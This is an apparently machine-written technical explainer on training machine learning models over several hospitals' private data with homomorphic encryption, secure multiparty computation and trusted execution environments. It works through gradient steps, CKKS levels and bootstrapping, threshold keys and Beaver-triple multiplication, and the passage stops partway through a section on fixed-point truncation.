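# Choosing between homomorphic encryption, secure multiparty computation and trusted execution environments for training machine learning models on sensitive distributed data

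## What is the problem, and what does each mechanism promise?

Homomorphic encryption (HE), secure multiparty computation (MPC) and trusted execution environments (TEEs) are techniques for computing on data while hiding it from whoever runs the computers. Organisations can use them to train a machine learning model on their combined records when they may not show those records to one another. Banks would like to learn fraud patterns from each other's transactions, and hospitals would like diagnostic models that draw on more patients than any one of them treats. The three techniques differ greatly in how they work, the resources they need and whom the organisations have to trust.

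Three hospitals, A, B and C, want to train a model that predicts whether a discharged patient will be readmitted within thirty days. They choose logistic regression, which is about the simplest model that still learns step by step. No hospital may see another's records, and the company that rents them computers may not see any records. A neural network has many more layers but learns by the same kind of step, so this example includes most of the difficulty.

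### One training step

A patient record is a list of numbers x (a constant 1, then age, blood values and so on, suitably scaled) together with a label y, which is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. The model is a list of weights w, one for each entry of x. Training repeats a single step, the gradient step, on one batch of B records after another:

w ← w − (η/B) Σ (σ(w·x) − y)x

The sum runs over the batch, η is a small constant known as the learning rate, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The step has four parts:

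1. The forward pass multiplies each entry of x by its weight, adds up the products to get z = w·x, and applies σ. The result p = σ(z) is the model's estimate of the chance that the patient returns.
2. The loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), measures how wrong the estimate was. It is near 0 when p is close to y and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong answer.
3. The backward pass asks how the loss changes as the weights change. The derivative of the loss with respect to z works out to p − y, and z changes with w at the rate x, so the gradient for one patient is (p − y)x.
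4. The update averages the gradients over the batch and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction.

The update uses only the derivative, so a protected computation can skip the loss and its logarithms. For records with d entries, it needs about 2d multiplications per patient, a similar number of additions, and one evaluation of σ. HE and MPC handle addition and multiplication well, but σ is harder to compute because it is neither.

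The values of η, B, the number of steps and the starting weights can be public. The records and labels are private, and so is everything the step calculates from them: z, p, p − y and each gradient. After the first update, the weights are private too. Suppose they start at zero and the first batch holds one patient from hospital C, with x = (1, 0.6, −1.2) and y = 1. Then p = σ(0) = 0.5, the gradient is −0.5x, and with η = 0.1 the new weights are (0.05, 0.03, −0.06). Anyone who sees these weights can recover the patient's record and label. The first entry of x is always 1, so the first weight must equal η(y − 0.5). It is positive, so y = 1, and dividing all the weights by 0.05 gives back 1, 0.6 and −1.2.

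The same method works from any known starting weights if it is applied to the change in w. With a batch of 64 patients, the change reflects a sum over all of them, which makes individual records harder to recover but doesn't guarantee that they stay private. The same leak can occur in federated learning, where each organisation trains on its own machines and sends out only model updates. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), knowing the previous model and one participant's update can be enough to infer a training example.

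So the weights have to stay hidden during training as well, which makes the arithmetic harder. In the first step w is public, and a hospital can compute w·x for its own patients without help. From the second step on, both w and x are secret, so the forward pass has to multiply two secret values.

### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

The hospitals surely encrypt their data already. Disk encryption protects stored records, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, protects them in transit. In its guide to privacy-enhancing technologies for statistical offices, the United Nations (2023) considers both mature but still finds many points where data are exposed. One is the gradient step, because an ordinary processor cannot evaluate σ(w·x) on conventionally encrypted numbers. It needs x in cleartext, so the decryption key must also be on the machine, and an administrator, or an intruder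 with an administrator's rights, can then copy the records. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, an article comparing the cryptographic and hardware approaches, many data breaches happen while data are decrypted for processing.

When the data has several owners, whoever receives one owner's records for training must be able to decrypt them. Encryption in transit therefore protects the records on the way but still exposes them to a recipient who isn't allowed to see them.

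Organisations also have non-technical alternatives, but the United Nations guide criticises most of them. A trusted third party could collect the data and train the model, but the law bars most statistical offices from giving sensitive data to any third party. A contract can assign blame after a leak, but it does not stop an insider or a cyberattack. Removing names and other identifiers makes the data less valuable, and attackers can often still re-identify people by linking the remaining data to other sources.

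### Who holds what, and who computes

The three hospitals' data is split horizontally, meaning they have the same columns for different patients. This is the easier case because the sum in the gradient step can be separated by hospital. If G_A is the sum of the gradients over A's patients in the batch, and likewise for B and C, then the update needs only G_A + G_B + G_C. If each hospital knew w, it could compute its own sum alone, and the only joint work would be adding the three sums.

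In a vertical split the owners hold different columns about the same people. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one city with many customers in common. Suppose hospital A holds blood results, B holds scans, and C knows which patients came back. Then z = w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B + w_C·x_C, and no hospital can finish the forward pass alone for even one patient. C holds the label y, but A and B need p − y to compute their parts of the gradient. The owners therefore have to exchange intermediate results for each patient, whereas in a horizontal split they could exchange totals. Avent and colleagues add that the training algorithm typically depends on the kind of model. The owners must also work out which rows belong to the same person. According to the United Nations guide, Italy's statistical institute and the Bank of Italy did this matching by tax code under MPC to produce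 statistics from combined family and mortgage data, without training a model.

The organisations that own the data need not be the ones that compute on it. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Secure multiparty computation* (2023) distinguishes input parties, who supply the data, computing parties, who do the work, and result parties, who receive the output, and it lets one organisation fill any number of these roles. The hospitals could run the protocol on their own machines, making each both a data owner and a computing party, or send their records in protected form to two or three outside servers. Outsourcing tends to be faster, because MPC often slows down as parties join. But a hospital that outsources must trust the servers not to collude, whereas one that computes for itself may, with the right protocol, need to trust nobody else.

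The trust required depends on the kind of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, like a technician at hospital B who runs the agreed software but keeps every log. A malicious adversary may do anything, including sending a wrong value to spoil the model or one crafted to make the others' replies reveal hidden information. Martindale, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report on nuclear inspections, observe that protection against malicious parties often adds a great deal of overhead. Probably for this reason, most research assumes a weaker adversary. Khan, Budzys and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2024 survey of nine HE and seventeen MPC systems for private machine learning, note that both techniques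 operate mainly under the semi-honest assumption.

Collusion concerns how many parties work together, which is separate from how each one behaves. Two semi-honest servers can still pool what they hold. A three-party protocol that assumes an "honest majority" tolerates one corrupt party but fails, possibly completely, if two are corrupt. A "dishonest majority" protocol protects A even if B and C collude, but it requires more computation and communication.

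Adversary models of this sort also do not cover deliberately false inputs. Hospital C can follow every instruction and still submit invented patients, in which case the computation runs correctly on false data.

### Hiding the inputs and limiting the result

A perfectly honest broker could collect all the records, train the model, hand over the final weights and forget everything else. ISO/IEC describes MPC as emulating a trusted third party of this sort, and the United Nations guide describes TEEs in nearly the same terms. Comparing a mechanism with this broker separates two concerns, which the guide calls input privacy and output privacy. Input privacy is about whether anyone learns more than they would have learned from the broker, and output privacy is about how much they would have learned from the broker in any case.

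HE, MPC and TEEs address only the first question. ISO/IEC illustrates this limit with the mean of two values. If A contributes 40 and learns that the mean is 50, A can work out that B contributed 60, however well the protocol hid it. The hospitals have a similar problem if, to save effort, they reveal the total G_A + G_B + G_C at each step. A and B can pool their parts and subtract them from the total to get G_C. If C had just one patient in the batch, the calculation above then recovers that patient's record from G_C. This can happen even when the protocol works correctly, because the hospitals chose to make every intermediate total part of the result.

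Releasing only the final weights is much safer, but those weights still depend on the patients' records. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), which trains a neural network on protected patient data, states that MPC cannot prevent leakage from the released output. It recommends combining MPC with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to mask any one person's contribution.

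### The three mechanisms

HE lets a machine do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Given encryptions of a and b, it can produce an encryption of a + b or a × b without the decryption key. For the hospitals, somebody generates a public and a private key, each hospital encrypts its records with the public key, and a single server runs the gradient steps on the ciphertexts. The server's operator never sees readable data, and the holder of the private key decrypts the final weights. The private key is the weak spot because its holder could also decrypt the records. Martindale and colleagues, who use the example of a research institute learning from many hospitals, mention a contract forbidding the server to pass the records on, while Avent and colleagues point to schemes that distribute the key among the parties so that none can decrypt alone. HE also doesn't verify the server's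 work, so a malicious server can run a different calculation, and detecting this takes additional, computationally heavy cryptographic proofs.

MPC splits each value among several machines so that none holds the whole value, even in encrypted form. In its simplest form, a hospital that wants to protect the value 7 picks two random numbers below 100, say 52 and 81, and then a third, 74, so that the total leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 100. It sends one of these secret shares to each of three computing parties. Any two shares are equally consistent with every possible value, so they reveal nothing. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its shares of them. To multiply them, the parties must exchange messages, and training involves an enormous number of multiplications. At the end, the parties hold shares of the model's weights, which they can combine or keep split and use for predictions.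 The data stay private as long as too few parties collude to reconstruct them. In the 2026 study of disease-associated cells, a network trained on shares of this kind kept high accuracy relative to cleartext training. That result was for small groups of patients and assumed semi-honest parties with an honest majority.

A TEE computes on cleartext, at close to the processor's normal speed, inside an area of the chip that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. The processor encrypts data before writing them to main memory. Before sending anything, the hospitals ask for an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program is running, and compare it with the program they agreed on. Each then sends its encrypted records along with the key. The program decrypts the records inside the protected area, trains the model and encrypts the finished weights. In the procedure that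 Martindale and colleagues describe, it releases the key to those weights only when every participant has confirmed receipt, so that nobody can get the model early. These protections depend on the chip working as its manufacturer intended, and on the program not leaking data through side channels such as the pattern of its memory accesses.

TEEs are a hardware protection supported by cryptography, though lists of privacy techniques often present them as a third cryptographic mechanism. Encryption covers the data outside the processor and a signature backs the attestation, but the chip's own access controls keep the operator away from the records during the calculation. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, a diagram places secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) under cryptography, but the text excludes them from the survey as a hardware approach. The distinction matters when a protection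 fails. An attacker who gets past a TEE's isolation finds all three hospitals' records in cleartext, whereas the server in the HE scheme, and each computing party in the MPC one, never had another hospital's records in readable form.

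## How does homomorphic encryption train a model?

Recent work on training under HE nearly always uses a scheme called CKKS, named after its designers Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. Some older schemes compute only on whole numbers, so the model must tolerate rounded weights. Another scheme, TFHE, works bit by bit and can exactly evaluate ReLU (the function max(0, z) that many neural networks apply between layers), but it cannot process many values in one operation. CKKS works directly on real numbers, thousands at a time, which is why Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026), in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, consider it well suited to deep networks.

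### What a ciphertext holds and what a server can do with it

A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, c₀ and c₁, whose coefficients are whole numbers modulo a very large number Q. The secret key s is also a polynomial. Whoever holds s computes c₀ + c₁s and gets the message multiplied by a fixed scale, such as 2⁴⁵, plus a small random error. Anyone without s faces the ring learning with errors problem, which no known algorithm solves efficiently. The error never goes away, so CKKS users accept it as a kind of rounding error and call the arithmetic approximate.

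A polynomial with N coefficients can hold N/2 real numbers, in positions called slots. With N = 2¹⁶, a common choice for training, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers. Suppose each hospital record has 25 entries and the hospitals pad it with zeros to 32. Then 1,024 patients' records fill one ciphertext, with a row of 32 slots for each patient. *FIDESlib* (2025), which presents a CKKS library for graphics processors (GPUs), uses batches of 1,024 records to train a logistic regression on 45,000 loan-eligibility records.

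Adding two ciphertexts adds their slots pairwise and takes little compute. Multiplying also works slot by slot, but the product of c₀ + c₁s and d₀ + d₁s contains a term in s², and the server needs a special public key to bring the result back to two polynomials (relinearisation). The scale also grows from 2⁴⁵ to 2⁹⁰, so the server divides it back down, and each such division removes one factor, called a level, from Q. A ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels, and once they run out the server can't multiply any further. Multiplying by a constant that the server knows in cleartext also uses up a level.

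Addition and multiplication act on each slot separately, so the server needs rotation to compute a dot product such as w·x. Rotation shifts all the slots along by a chosen number of places. To add up the slots (a, b, c, d), the server rotates by one and adds, which gives (a+b, b+c, c+d, d+a), then rotates the result by two and adds again, which puts a+b+c+d in every slot. Summing 32 slots takes five rotations. Rotations use no levels, but they are slow because a rotated ciphertext no longer matches the key and the server has to convert it back, which is called key switching. According to Njungle and colleagues, rotations account for more than half the running time when an encrypted network makes predictions.

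When the levels run out, the server bootstraps. By then the ciphertext's modulus has shrunk to q, the last factor of Q. The server first reinterprets the ciphertext's coefficients as numbers modulo the full Q. The ciphertext then decrypts to the message plus a multiple of q, which the server must remove without seeing it. To do this, it moves the coefficients of the encrypted sum into the slots, evaluates a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by q, and moves the results back.

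Bootstrapping itself consists of multiplications and rotations, so it uses up levels too. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) has a chain of levels that runs up to 31, but its training arithmetic never needs more than level 16. One refresh of a full ciphertext took 473 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, and kept about 17 bits of precision.

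More levels would delay the refresh, but they require a larger Q, which makes the encryption easier to break unless N also grows. Mihara's parameters at N = 2¹⁶ have an estimated security of 129 to 131 bits (an attacker would need about 2¹²⁹ operations or more), barely over the usual target of 128. Doubling N allows more levels but roughly doubles the time and memory needed throughout. In *HE-OFT*, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) multiplied two ciphertexts on one processor core in 39, 83 and 175 milliseconds at N = 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, respectively. Their ciphertexts at N = 2¹⁵ occupy 4 MiB with eight factors in Q, about 32 times the space that the same 16,384 numbers need in cleartext.

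### Polynomials in place of the sigmoid, ReLU and softmax

The sigmoid contains an exponential and a division, and the server can only add and multiply. So it evaluates a polynomial that stays close to σ over the range where z ought to fall. *Enhancing Noisy Functional Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), which trains logistic regression under a related type of encryption, uses the degree-3 polynomial with the smallest squared error on the interval from −8 to 8. Working out that fit gives

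g(z) = 0.5 + 0.1501z − 0.00159z³

After the first step, the weights are (0.05, 0.03, −0.06), so a second step on the same record from hospital C (y = 1) has z = 0.14. The true sigmoid is 0.535 and g gives 0.521, so p − y is −0.479 instead of −0.465, and the step is about 3% too long. The error can be larger at other values of z. At z = 2, for example, the sigmoid is 0.88 and g is 0.79. When z is between about 4 and 7, g is above 1, so a patient with y = 1 moves the weights the wrong way. The same happens for a patient with y = 0 when z is between about −7 and −4, where g is below 0. These wrong steps are small because g goes above 1 or below 0 by at most about 0.06 in these ranges.

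Outside the interval, the polynomial can make training diverge. At z = 12 the sigmoid is practically 1, but g is −0.45. The server then changes the weights as if the estimate were far too low, which pushes z up and makes g even lower at the next step, and training diverges. The hospitals therefore have to scale their records so that z stays small, without anyone watching z during training. Mihara had a similar problem in cleartext trials of a small network with a polynomial activation. On a breast cancer dataset, all ten runs diverged with standard z-score scaling of the columns, while scaling each column to a fixed range gave about 96% accuracy.

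The straight line 0.5 + 0.25z takes less computation than the cubic, and *Enhancing Noisy Functional Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* uses it instead when records have many columns. Its value falls outside the range 0 to 1 when z is below −2 or above 2.

Low-degree polynomials approximate ReLU poorly because it has a sharp corner at zero. Designers often replace it with z² or, as Mihara does, z² + z, which uses a single level. Njungle and colleagues link the square function, together with computationally intensive bootstrapping, to the shallow depth and limited accuracy of early encrypted networks. The server also needs the activation's derivative for the backward pass. In *HADES*, Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav (2026) fit a polynomial to the sigmoid and differentiate that polynomial, so the backward pass matches the function used in the forward pass.

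Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Numerically stable implementations first subtract the largest score. Exponentiation, division and finding the maximum are all awkward for CKKS. At the output of a network, the designer can avoid softmax by training on squared error, whose gradient there is the difference between prediction and label. Softmax also appears inside transformers, the networks behind language models, where it sets how much weight the model gives to each of the other words when processing a word.

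An earlier system by Rho and colleagues replaced the attention softmax with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖q − k‖²/c), where q and k are the vectors that describe two words and c is a constant. The kernel needs no division and no maximum, and its exponent is never positive, so the result stays between 0 and 1 and a polynomial can approximate it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared softmax with this kernel and a simpler one based on ReLU in *FELID*. When they fine-tuned without encryption, the average score over three language tasks was 0.754 for softmax and between 0.754 and 0.760 for the kernels, so the substitution itself seems to have little effect on performance.

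Functional bootstrapping can also compute the activation function with very little extra computation. Bootstrapping already evaluates a polynomial, and the functional version chooses that polynomial so that the refreshed ciphertext contains σ(z) or ReLU(z) instead of z. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) applies this to the sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and reports plain refreshes of up to 16,384 real numbers in under 5 milliseconds on a recent workstation GPU. That is about a hundred times faster than Mihara's refresh, but the fast version has only one level available between refreshes, and its sigmoid is accurate to about eight bits. The resulting error of around 0.004 may be fine for an activation but would be much larger than many of the changes that training makes to a weight.

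### The hospitals' gradient step, counted in levels

The server has three ciphertexts. The first, X, holds the data of 1,024 patients, with one row of 32 slots per patient. The second holds the labels, and the third repeats the 32 weights in every row. One training step then works as follows.

| Operation | Rotations | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply weights and records slot by slot | 0 | 1 |
| Add up the 32 products in each row to get z | 5 | 0 |
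| Erase the leftover values in the other slots and copy z along the row | 5 | 1 |
| Evaluate g(z) | 0 | 2 |
| Subtract the labels | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the records | 0 | 1 |
| Add up the 1,024 rows | 10 | 0 |
| Subtract the result from the weights | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 5 |

The erasing uses one level because the server multiplies by a pattern of ones and zeros. The cubic uses two, one to compute z² and one to multiply it by 0.00159z. The factor η/B uses no extra level if the server includes it in the coefficients of g and the hospitals scale their labels to match. The server can save a level by computing z³x as z² times zx, which brings the step down to four levels.

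Zhang and colleagues use parameters that leave 12 levels after each bootstrap. At five levels per step, the hospitals could take two steps before the weights need another bootstrap. Only the weights need bootstrapping, because the server keeps the original ciphertexts of the records and can reuse them at every step. Logistic regression under HE is already quick on a GPU. *FIDESlib* reports 23 milliseconds for an iteration on an RTX 4090 and 169 for an iteration with a bootstrap, so the bootstrap takes about six times as long as the learning. With a bootstrap at every second step, one pass over the 45,000 loan records (44 batches) would take a little over 4 seconds. On a CPU, with the open-source library OpenFHE, an iteration with a bootstrap took 16 seconds.

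How the data is split makes little difference as long as all three hospitals encrypt under the same key. In a horizontal split, the server computes a gradient sum for each hospital and adds the three. In a vertical split, each hospital encrypts its own columns with zeros in place of the other hospitals' columns, and the server adds the three ciphertexts to get complete records. This addition uses no levels and requires no further messages, but the hospitals must first agree on which row belongs to which patient.

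### Why training is harder than prediction

A server that only makes predictions (inference) often holds the model in cleartext and multiplies encrypted data by known numbers. In training, the weights are secret too, so the server multiplies ciphertexts by ciphertexts. Kanpak and colleagues timed the last layer of a classifier with encrypted weights at 39 milliseconds for an encrypted input and 5.4 milliseconds for a cleartext one. They measured prediction, but a training step uses the same kind of multiplication.

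The backward pass is harder in a network with several layers than in logistic regression, which has only a single row of weights. The forward pass multiplies by a weight matrix W, and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose, in which rows and columns are exchanged. The server has packed W in an order that suits the forward pass. The obvious way to rearrange the slots is to mask out individual entries, but each mask uses up a level.

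Mihara avoids this by storing W along its diagonals. For a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), the server keeps (a, e, i), (b, f, g) and (c, d, h). To multiply the matrix by x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), the server multiplies these diagonals elementwise by x, x rotated by one place and x rotated by two places, respectively, and adds the results. The diagonals of the transposed matrix, (a, e, i), (d, h, c) and (g, b, f), are rotations of the stored ones. The server can therefore get the transpose by rotation alone, which uses up no levels, though each rotation still requires a key switch.

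Prediction also ends after a fixed number of layers, while each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so levels run out repeatedly and small errors accumulate. Mihara compared the encrypted weights with those of an identical network trained without encryption, and the largest difference was 0.00065 after 100 updates and 0.0066 after 1,000. This difference grew about as fast as the number of updates, which did no visible harm in that run but would be a concern in one a hundred times longer.

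The server cannot see the loss during encrypted training, so it can't tell whether the model has diverged or stopped improving. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) identifies this as a central limitation of keeping a model encrypted throughout training. The hospitals can fix the number of steps and the learning rate beforehand, or they can occasionally decrypt a checkpoint to check progress. Each decrypted checkpoint reveals an intermediate model, with the associated risks.

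Finally, training needs many examples, and therefore large batches. Njungle and colleagues treat fast batch processing as a precondition for training deep networks under HE, but they measured only inference. Their encrypted ResNet-20, a small image classifier by current standards, took 8.9 seconds per image in batches of 512 and used 99 GB of memory. At that speed, one forward pass over the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the benchmark they used, would take about five days.

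### A small network and a small transformer

Progress has been quick since the 2024 survey by Khan and colleagues. *ReBoot* (2025) describes itself as the first work to go beyond logistic regression and fine-tuning and train neural networks with CKKS without help from the key holder during training. Mihara's system, published in November 2026, works in the same setting and has more complete measurements.

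Mihara trained a network with 196 inputs, 32 hidden units and 16 outputs (6,832 parameters) on 4,800 MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The server made ten passes over the images in batches of 48, which took 1,000 updates and 4,000 bootstraps. Training took 2,967 seconds (49 minutes) on one RTX 4090. The network classified 90.35% of test images correctly, against 90.41% for the same network trained on unencrypted data. Both figures come from a single set of starting weights. In a separate check over 100 updates, the GPU produced exactly the same weights as a 12-thread processor and was 49 times faster.

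The lower accuracy comes mostly from limited training rather than encryption. Cleartext versions of the same network reach about 95% when they train on all 60,000 MNIST images for fifty passes. Doing the same training under encryption would take around 52 hours at Mihara's speed per image.

Bootstrapping took 1.9 of the 2.7 seconds in an average update, so small decisions about packing have large effects. In earlier runs on the processor, Mihara packed 48 images into space for 64, which requires masking that can use up an extra level, and the server needed four bootstraps per update. With full batches of 64, it needed two, and the ten passes took half as long with almost the same accuracy (90.36%).

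Mihara's system is harder to compare with *ReBoot* because the two differed in batch size, accuracy and security. On the same processor, one pass over 1,008 images took *ReBoot*'s released code 3,600 seconds and Mihara's code 1,608 seconds. Mihara's run used a larger batch and reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for *ReBoot*. Mihara estimates that *ReBoot*'s released settings offer only about 122 bits of security.

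In FELID, the server fine-tunes a model already trained on public text. It holds the original weights in cleartext and trains only the small matrices that LoRA adds, which stay encrypted along with the client's data. The model is a two-layer relative of the language model BERT, with 768 numbers per word and texts of up to 128 words or word pieces. One batch of 16 texts took 650.6 seconds on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, compared with 5,238 seconds for the method of Rho and colleagues on the same machine. Zhang and colleagues re-implemented that method because the original ran on different hardware with proprietary software.

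| Seconds per batch of 16 | Rho and colleagues, re-run | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products, forward pass | 1,429 | 68 |
| Matrix products, backward pass | 2,377 | 164 |
| Bootstrapping | 1,063 | 388 |
| Other non-linear functions | 338 | 11 |
| Optimiser | 31 | 20 |
| Total | 5,238 | 651 |

Nearly four fifths of the saving came from the matrix products, mostly because of how the numbers are packed into ciphertexts. Rho and colleagues put each text in its own ciphertexts, row by row. To multiply by a weight matrix, the server then has to add neighbouring numbers within a ciphertext, which takes rotations. Zhang and colleagues pack by column and put the matching entries of all 16 texts side by side, so a weighted sum of columns consists mostly of plain additions between ciphertexts. For the products with the frozen attention weights in one layer, rotations fell from 102,480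 to 480 and levels from three to one.

Training needs fewer bootstraps because it uses fewer levels. The attention kernel and the product after it now take 6 levels instead of 12, and the number of bootstraps per batch fell from 2,300 to 919. To save four levels, Zhang and colleagues accepted about 16% more key switches in the kernel. Functional bootstrapping also helped, because the server no longer evaluates the activations separately. The layer between the attention blocks now needs six bootstraps instead of eighteen.

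Bootstrapping took a fifth of the time in the older method and takes 60% in the newer one, so further work on matrix products can't bring another eightfold speedup. With the simpler kernel, encrypted LoRA training matched cleartext LoRA on one task (an F1 score of 0.832 for both) but scored 0.782 against cleartext's 0.827 on another, which tests how well the model judges sentence similarity.

One of the three tasks, the paraphrase set MRPC, has about 3,700 training examples. Even at 650 seconds per batch, five passes over them, the number Zhang and colleagues used, would take nearly nine days on one H200. BERT's standard version has six times as many layers as the model they trained.

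### Who holds the key

Mihara assumes one trusted key owner, and in FELID the client who owns the data also owns the key. This suits a single hospital that rents a server. Three hospitals training a model together would have to trust the key holder and the server never to combine the key with the encrypted data.

Under a multi-key scheme, each hospital encrypts with its own key. When the server combines data from all three, the result grows to four polynomials and decrypts as c₀ + c_A s_A + c_B s_B + c_C s_C, so reading it requires all three keys. The hospitals need no joint setup, and a fourth could join later. But ciphertexts grow with each added owner, and multiplication takes more computation. A variant called xMK-CKKS avoids this growth by merging the keys. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* describes a federated learning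 protocol in which xMK-CKKS protects the participants' local updates, while the server still sees the combined model.

Threshold schemes suit the hospitals better. Each hospital picks a secret polynomial, and the system's secret key is the sum s = s_A + s_B + s_C, which nobody computes. Each publishes a piece derived from its secret, and the pieces add up to one public key. Everybody encrypts under this key, and the ciphertexts stay at two polynomials however many owners take part. To decrypt, each hospital computes its term c₁s_A, c₁s_B or c₁s_C, adds extra noise and shares the result. Adding all the terms to c₀ gives the message. Without the extra noise, anyone who knows c₁ could recover A's secret from c₁s_A.

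Kanpak and colleagues point out that if a hospital waits to see the others' pieces of the public key, it can choose its own piece so that it alone knows the secret key matching the total. To prevent this, every hospital commits to its piece before anyone reveals one, which takes one more round of communication. The hospitals can also set the decryption threshold lower than three. If any two can decrypt, training can continue when one is offline, but two colluding hospitals can read everything. Joint decryption also requires some trust in the server. Kanpak and colleagues show that a dishonest server could submit any ciphertext for decryption, and the data owners couldn't tell it from a legitimate request.

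The server's arithmetic is the same as under an ordinary key, but the hospitals must now exchange data. In Kanpak and colleagues' implementation with ten organisations, each one sends 344 MiB at the start, mainly to create the keys for multiplication and rotation. Decrypting the final model takes one more small message from each. Refreshing can require the hospitals to exchange a lot of data, and there are two ways to do it.

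The server can bootstrap alone if the owners have jointly created bootstrapping keys, which took 8.7 GiB of traffic and 46 seconds. Alternatively, the owners can do a collective refresh, combining masked shares to turn an exhausted ciphertext into a fresh one without anyone seeing the content. Kanpak and colleagues measured both methods, though only for answering queries with an encrypted model that was already trained. For a query with a hundred possible answers, the collective refresh took 113 seconds, against 1,468 for bootstrapping on one processor core. But the refresh needed every owner online and moved about 1.6 GiB per query, so after about six queries it had used more traffic than creating the bootstrapping keys.

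Collective refresh also uses no levels, so the chain can be short and N can be small. Two systems from 2021 relied on this: SPINDLE, for linear models and logistic regression, and POSEIDON, for neural networks. POSEIDON works with N = 2¹³ and six levels, and a multiplication there should take about an eighth of the computation it takes at N = 2¹⁶. Kanpak and colleagues quote 5,283 seconds for POSEIDON to train a small image network among ten owners.

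HADES, from 2026, follows POSEIDON's approach with the same N and the same number of levels, and it refreshes the weights after every update. The hospitals' step would fit, since it would use five of the six levels. HADES usually encrypts only some of the features to save time, but one of its timings is for a fully encrypted case close to the hospitals' example. In that case, ten owners trained a network with a hidden layer of 64 units on about 400 breast cancer records of 30 columns each. Ten passes over the data took 202 seconds with one record per owner in each update, and 116 seconds with two. The accuracy figures for HADES come from cleartext simulations of the encrypted arithmetic.

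For larger models, Sav, the lead author of POSEIDON and a co-author of HADES, has moved away from encrypted training. She designed HE-OFT with Kanpak and Küpçü to fine-tune standard-sized transformers. Each data owner trains in cleartext on its own machines and encrypts only its finished contribution. The three researchers judged gradient steps under encryption impractical at that scale.

The GPU speeds that Mihara and Zhang and colleagues achieved might change that judgement, but both used a single key. Kanpak and colleagues found no GPU library that bootstraps under a jointly created key. They timed one bootstrap at 2.3 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, compared with about 23 seconds on a processor core. At the H100's rate, the 4,000 bootstraps in Mihara's digit experiment would take two and a half hours, rather than the roughly half an hour they took with one key owner.

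## How does secure multiparty computation train a model?

MPC divides the work of training among several computing parties, whereas homomorphic encryption leaves nearly all of it to one server. The parties do ordinary whole-number arithmetic on secret shares and exchange messages throughout training. In *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) put the processor time for one MPC operation at nanoseconds or microseconds, against milliseconds for one operation under fully homomorphic encryption. The bottleneck in MPC is the network rather than the processor, so designers mostly try to send less data in fewer rounds.

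### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose two servers, P and Q, train the hospitals' model on shares modulo 100, as in the earlier three-party example. A hospital splits x = 7 into 62 for P and 45 for Q, and y = 5 into 91 for P and 14 for Q.

To add x and y, each server adds its own shares, which leaves P with 53 and Q with 59, which are shares of 12. To multiply x by a public number, each server multiplies its share of x by that number. The servers can therefore compute any weighted sum with public weights without exchanging messages.

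Multiplying by secret weights is harder because the product (62 + 45)(91 + 14) contains the terms 62 × 14 and 45 × 91, and no single server has both factors of either. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before training, a dealer picks random numbers a and b, computes c = ab, and gives each server a share of all three. If a = 30 and b = 40, then c is 1,200, which leaves a remainder of 0.

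| Value | Server P | Server Q | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| y | 91 | 14 | 5 |
| a | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| b | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| c = ab | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| x − a | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| y − b | 66 | 99 | 65 |
| xy | 43 | 92 | 35 |

The servers send each other their shares of x − a and y − b, so both learn the numbers 77 and 65. This tells them nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and neither server knows them. Since x = 77 + a and y = 65 + b, the product is

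xy = 77·65 + 77b + 65a + c

and each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. P gets 77·65 + 77·25 + 65·12 + 33 = 7,743, which leaves 43. Q leaves out the public term 77·65, which must count only once, and gets 77·15 + 65·18 + 67 = 2,392, which leaves 92. The two results add up to 135, or 35 modulo 100.

Real systems work modulo 2⁶⁴ because processors already do, so each server sends 16 bytes per multiplication, in one round of communication. The servers can do a million independent multiplications in the same round, so the number of rounds depends on how many multiplications must be done in sequence. Each multiplication needs a fresh triple, because if the servers masked two different values with the same a, subtracting the opened numbers would reveal the difference between the values.

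### Fixed-point numbers and truncation

Shares are whole numbers, but weights and blood values are fractions, so MPC systems multiply every number by a fixed scale, typically 2¹⁶, and round it. For example, 1.5 becomes 98,304. The product of two scaled numbers contains the scale twice, so the servers divide it by 2¹⁶. Each server can do this step, called truncation, on its own share, but the result is sometimes badly wrong.

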